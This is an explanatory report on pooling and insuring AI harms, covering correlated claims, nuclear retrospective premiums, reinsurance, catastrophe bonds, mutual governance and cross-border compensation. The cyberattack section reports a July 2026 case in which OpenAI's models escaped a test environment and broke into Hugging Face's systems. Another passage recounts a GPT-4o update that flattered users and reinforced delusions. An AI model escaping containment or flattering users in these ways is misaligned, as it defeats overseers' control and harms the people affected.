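Suppose a fund covers 100,000 delivery robots, each with a 1 percent chance of injuring someone in a given year. It expects 1,000 claims. The standard deviation measures how far a year's claims typically stray from that average:

SD = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

Here n is the number of robots, p is each robot's chance of causing a claim, and ρ is the correlation between any two robots. A correlation of 0 means one robot's accident doesn't change the chance of another's, and 1 means they always have accidents in the same year.

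If the correlation ρ is 0, the standard deviation is about 31 claims, so the fund can expect between 940 and 1,060 claims in roughly 19 years out of 20. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 995. This small correlation has a large effect because it applies between each robot and 99,999 others.

A rare software fault is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01 between injuries caused by different robots. Suppose a fund covers 100,000 robots, and in 99 years out of 100, 0.9 percent of them injure someone, but once a century a faulty update raises this to 10.9 percent. Each robot's average annual risk is 1 percent, but the fund gets about 900 claims in an ordinary year and 10,900 in the bad one.

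If the fund collects enough for 1,000 claims every year, it needs 99 ordinary years to save for the year with the faulty update. If the update comes in the tenth year, the fund can't pay 9,000 of the claims.

Adding more of the same robots doesn't help.

| Robots covered | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
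| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 995 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 9,950 |

When losses are independent, a larger pool is more predictable relative to its size, but with a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays about as large as the expected number of claims even as the pool grows. Adding different robots helps. If ten makers with separate software each supplied 10,000 of the 100,000 robots, and faults at different makers were unrelated, the standard deviation would fall from 995 to about 316.

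AI developers are much more concentrated than that. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering, and withdrew it a week later after users found that it could reinforce delusions. Such mistakes do less damage than they otherwise could because each company runs several families of models, many applications can switch to another company's model, and developers can correct a fault quickly once somebody notices it.

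Insurers have survived correlated software failures. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in 2024 and caused insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums. But cyber policies have low limits and many exclusions, so customers bore some of the loss. A no-fault law that promises benefits to every injured person can't use such limits and exclusions to protect its fund. Workers' compensation insurers can't exclude AI either, so they would have the same problem if one update injured workers in hundreds of warehouses.

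### Six kinds of harm

| Harm | Defined payers? | Recognisable physical injury? | Roughly independent losses? | Can the payer reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot collisions | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Mistaken medical advice | In hospitals | Often hard to separate from the illness | Partly | Yes |
| Financial loss | Usually | No | Not when markets fall | Not when markets fall |
| Discrimination | Usually | No | No | Yes |
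| Cyberattack | Often not | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Catastrophe | Sometimes | Usually | No | Yes, but it couldn't pay |

**Robot collisions** are the AI harm most like work injuries. A state could register robots as it registers cars and charge a levy on each one. A faulty update could still injure many people, but an operator can stop its fleet after the first few reports.

**Mistaken medical advice** is harder to pool. A fund could charge hospitals and their suppliers for each use of a diagnostic tool, but it would be hard to charge anyone for a model that a patient downloaded for free. Correlated errors are also less obvious here. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, but a model that overlooks a rare condition may overlook it in every patient who describes it the same way. Nobody may notice for months or years, and the claims would then arrive together. A fund limited to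 hospital AI would probably still work, because hospitals keep records and can be told to stop using a tool, but one covering all medical advice from chatbots probably wouldn't.

**Financial loss** can't be pooled when it comes from the market, which is why Logue leaves it out. An AI agent's unauthorised purchases are easier to cover because a spending limit caps the total loss, even if one bug affects every user on the same day. If a million users each have a $100 limit, the bug can't cost more than $100 million before somebody resets the limits.

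With **discrimination**, the payers can fix the problem, but it is hard to tell what each person lost. Suppose hiring software wrongly marks down applicants over 50. Forty of them apply for one job, and at most one could have got it. A fund could pay all forty a small sum or try to guess which one to compensate. The flaw would also affect applicants at every other employer that used the software. Applicants may care more about stopping the practice, which a court or regulator can order, than about a small payment. A no-fault fund would pay without deciding whether anyone had discriminated.

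After **cyberattacks**, the party who should pay usually cannot be found. The victim may not know who attacked or which AI model the attacker used, so a fund could not easily charge the developer. An exception is the July 2026 case CSIS describes, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted this, but Hugging Face had no contract with it and had to ask for the logs and for $100 million in computing power.

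Insurance can also encourage attackers. Trout compares ransomware with kidnapping, where criminals may prefer victims whose insurer will pay. Victims can do much to prevent an attack by installing security updates, but they now have less time to do so. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS cites, found that attackers took more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 but only about ten hours in 2026.

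**Catastrophes** are too large to pool. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if an AI system that controls critical infrastructure fails. A pandemic could be far worse. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic of that size, no pool of AI companies could pay for it. The companies might be able to prevent it, though, so the best reason to make them insure against catastrophe is that an insurer might force them to take more care.

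### How the nuclear industry pays

American nuclear operators have had to plan for very large losses since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes two layers of cover. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million each. Operators owe these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident and don't pay into a fund beforehand.

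If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, private insurance would pay the first $500 million and the 95 reactors in the scheme would pay $100 million each. The reactors can pay up to about $15 billion in total, according to the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. A 5 percent surcharge would add $7.9 million per reactor, bringing the total, including private insurance, to a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide more relief, so the victims of a $50 billion accident would have no guarantee of compensation for most of their losses.

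Operators pay the same share for every large reactor, however safe it is. This does little to reward a careful operator, but it gives every operator a reason to worry about careless ones.

Two insurers cover the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, covers harm to the public. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as less safe. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers the operators' own losses.

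These insurers seem to have judged the risk well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident for every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A later review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But their confidence had limits, and the pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation.

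The nuclear model would be harder to use for AI. If five developers shared the $9.5 billion in the example, each would owe $1.9 billion instead of $100 million. They might also have to pay just as their revenue falls, because a disaster at one company could lead customers to abandon all of them.

CSIS adds that reactors are in known places, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. Suppose one model leads hospitals to miss 20,000 diagnoses, at a cost of $1 million each. If the law treats this as one event, the first insurer pays $500 million and the other developers share the remaining $19.5 billion. If it treats each diagnosis as a separate event, the other developers pay nothing. Any AI scheme would have to define an event in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017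 cyberattack until they settled in 2024.

### Reinsurance, bonds and the state

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against unusually bad years. Reinsurers cover hurricanes, which damage thousands of houses at once, by combining them with earthquakes and other unrelated risks. CSIS argues that reinsurance stops working when one model can cause losses everywhere, because the pool is then "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". This is too strong for moderate losses, which reinsurers could combine with unrelated risks in the same way.

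The delivery-robot fund could do the same. Suppose it pays for up to 1,500 claims a year itself and buys reinsurance for the rest. The reinsurer expects to pay 9,400 claims once a century, or 94 a year on average. Even if it charges twice the average cost of those claims, the fund's total cost is only about 9 percent above the average cost of all claims. So a faulty robot update needn't rule out a no-fault fund, unless the loss is so large that the reinsurers can't pay it either.

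A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead. They pay in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. This solves the problem of a company going bankrupt before it can pay. Catastrophe bonds are expensive, however, and provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors would also know much less about a new AI model than its developer does.

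Governments have backed insurance where private cover disappeared. Britain helped set up Pool Re, a mutual for terrorism insurance, in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, one Chicago airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal backstop for terrorism losses. Trout and colleagues call that programme a subsidy and cite evidence that it has weakened the incentive to reduce risk. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, in which the industry has to pay a large amount before the government does.

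| Design | Who pays | When they pay | Main problem for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | Member companies | Mostly in advance | Few members, who may all suffer at once |
| Retrospective premiums | Every company in the industry | After the disaster | Companies may no longer have the money |
| Reinsurance | Other insurers | After the loss, for a yearly premium | Limited capacity for the largest losses |
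| Catastrophe bond | Investors | In advance | High cost, and disputes over what counts as a disaster |
| State backstop | Taxpayers, at least at first | After the disaster | Companies may take more risks |

### Proposals for AI pools

Several writers have proposed pools for AI since 2025, nearly all of them for disasters and not for broken hips.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, each for at least $2 billion against named catastrophes such as biological attacks. An insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent would not meet this requirement. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers to create a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an obvious interest in such ideas. Still, the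 argument for a specialised insurer is convincing, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake will examine a model more closely than one for which AI is among many minor risks.

Trout thinks a compensation fund financed by a flat tax, like the US oil spill fund, gives companies the least reason to be careful.

A proposal on the legal site Lawfare would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. If a company caused $30 billion of damage and could pay only $10 billion, four competitors might each owe $5 billion of the rest. This would give the companies a strong reason to watch one another, but a careful company could be ruined by the actions of a competitor it had no power to stop.

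AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds and argues that they could also push developers to adopt tougher safety standards. Trout and colleagues would combine ordinary insurance, an industry mutual, bonds and a government backstop. CSIS also wants a federal backstop for losses that exceed the industry's own funds, but only after the government has collected better data on AI incidents. Collecting the data first makes sense, since nobody yet knows how large each layer of coverage should be.

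### Who would run an AI mutual

Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses. Trout attributes this to members who own the insurer, understand the work and put pressure on one another. But if five AI developers owned a mutual, they would elect its board, and the people their systems injured would have no vote.

The owners and the injured share some interests, but not all. If the mutual pays $200 million a year in claims, it can save $20 million either by preventing a tenth of the injuries or by cutting the average payment by a tenth. Trout recognises a related danger under negligence law. Courts often judge carelessness by the industry's normal practice, so an insurer for the whole industry may prefer to keep safety standards low. Strict liability would remove most of that temptation. Benefits set by law and an independent body to decide disputes would make it harder to save money by underpaying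 people.

Workers are the easiest group to represent. German accident insurers already give them half the votes, and unions could fill similar seats in a mutual for AI injuries at work. Users are harder to represent because there are so many of them, and so are bystanders, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. A government could appoint people from patient, disability and consumer groups, but the developers would outvote a few such members every time. Giving these members a veto over a few decisions, such as claims rules and the publication of incident reports, would work better, and the developers' engineers could run most of the safety work.

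The developers would also have to decide how to divide the votes. The largest company could dominate if votes depended on premiums, while the smaller ones could push costs onto it if each company had one vote. More seriously, if the law required insurance, the existing developers could shut out a new competitor by refusing to cover it. The law should therefore make the mutual accept any developer that meets its published safety standards, and let a regulator review those standards.

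CSIS accepts that it is uncomfortable to let private insurers set public safety rules when voters can't remove them. It replies that legislation often arrives too late or not at all. That is a reason to let a mutual act first, but a regulator should still be able to overrule it.

### Harm across borders

Work-injury schemes mostly charge employers in their own country or state, but an AI developer can injure people in places where it has no office, staff or insurance.

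In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but it is unclear whether the American developer is. If the local company has no money, an injured patient may get nothing. Tran also warns that relying on private insurance could deepen inequality, because some countries have weak insurance markets.

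A country could charge a levy on every AI product sold there and pay its own residents from the money. This would work well for robots, which have to pass through customs, but poorly for a model that anyone can download.

It could also refuse entry to developers without insurance. Nearly all major oil ports already require tankers to have insurance against spills and collisions, which mostly comes from mutuals that shipowners run. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used this requirement to cut Iran's oil exports by blocking the insurance that tankers needed. But a small country that wants access to an American chatbot has less bargaining power than a large port. If the country demands expensive insurance, the developer might leave.

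A treaty could give small countries more power by setting the same requirement everywhere. International nuclear agreements generally send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. That rule is simple to apply to a reactor, but an AI accident might involve a developer in California, a data centre in Ireland and a patient in Manila. The patient's country would be the fairest choice, since the patient can least afford to sue abroad. Tran doubts that governments competing over AI will cooperate easily, so a treaty may be a long way off.

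Even with a treaty, countries would have to agree on how much to pay. If the fund replaces lost wages, an injury costs it ten times as much in a country where wages are ten times higher. A developer charged on that basis would save more by making its chatbot safe in English than in Tagalog. The treaty could avoid this by charging developers the same amount for the same injury everywhere. After paying the patient, the fund could spend the rest on health care in the patient's country.
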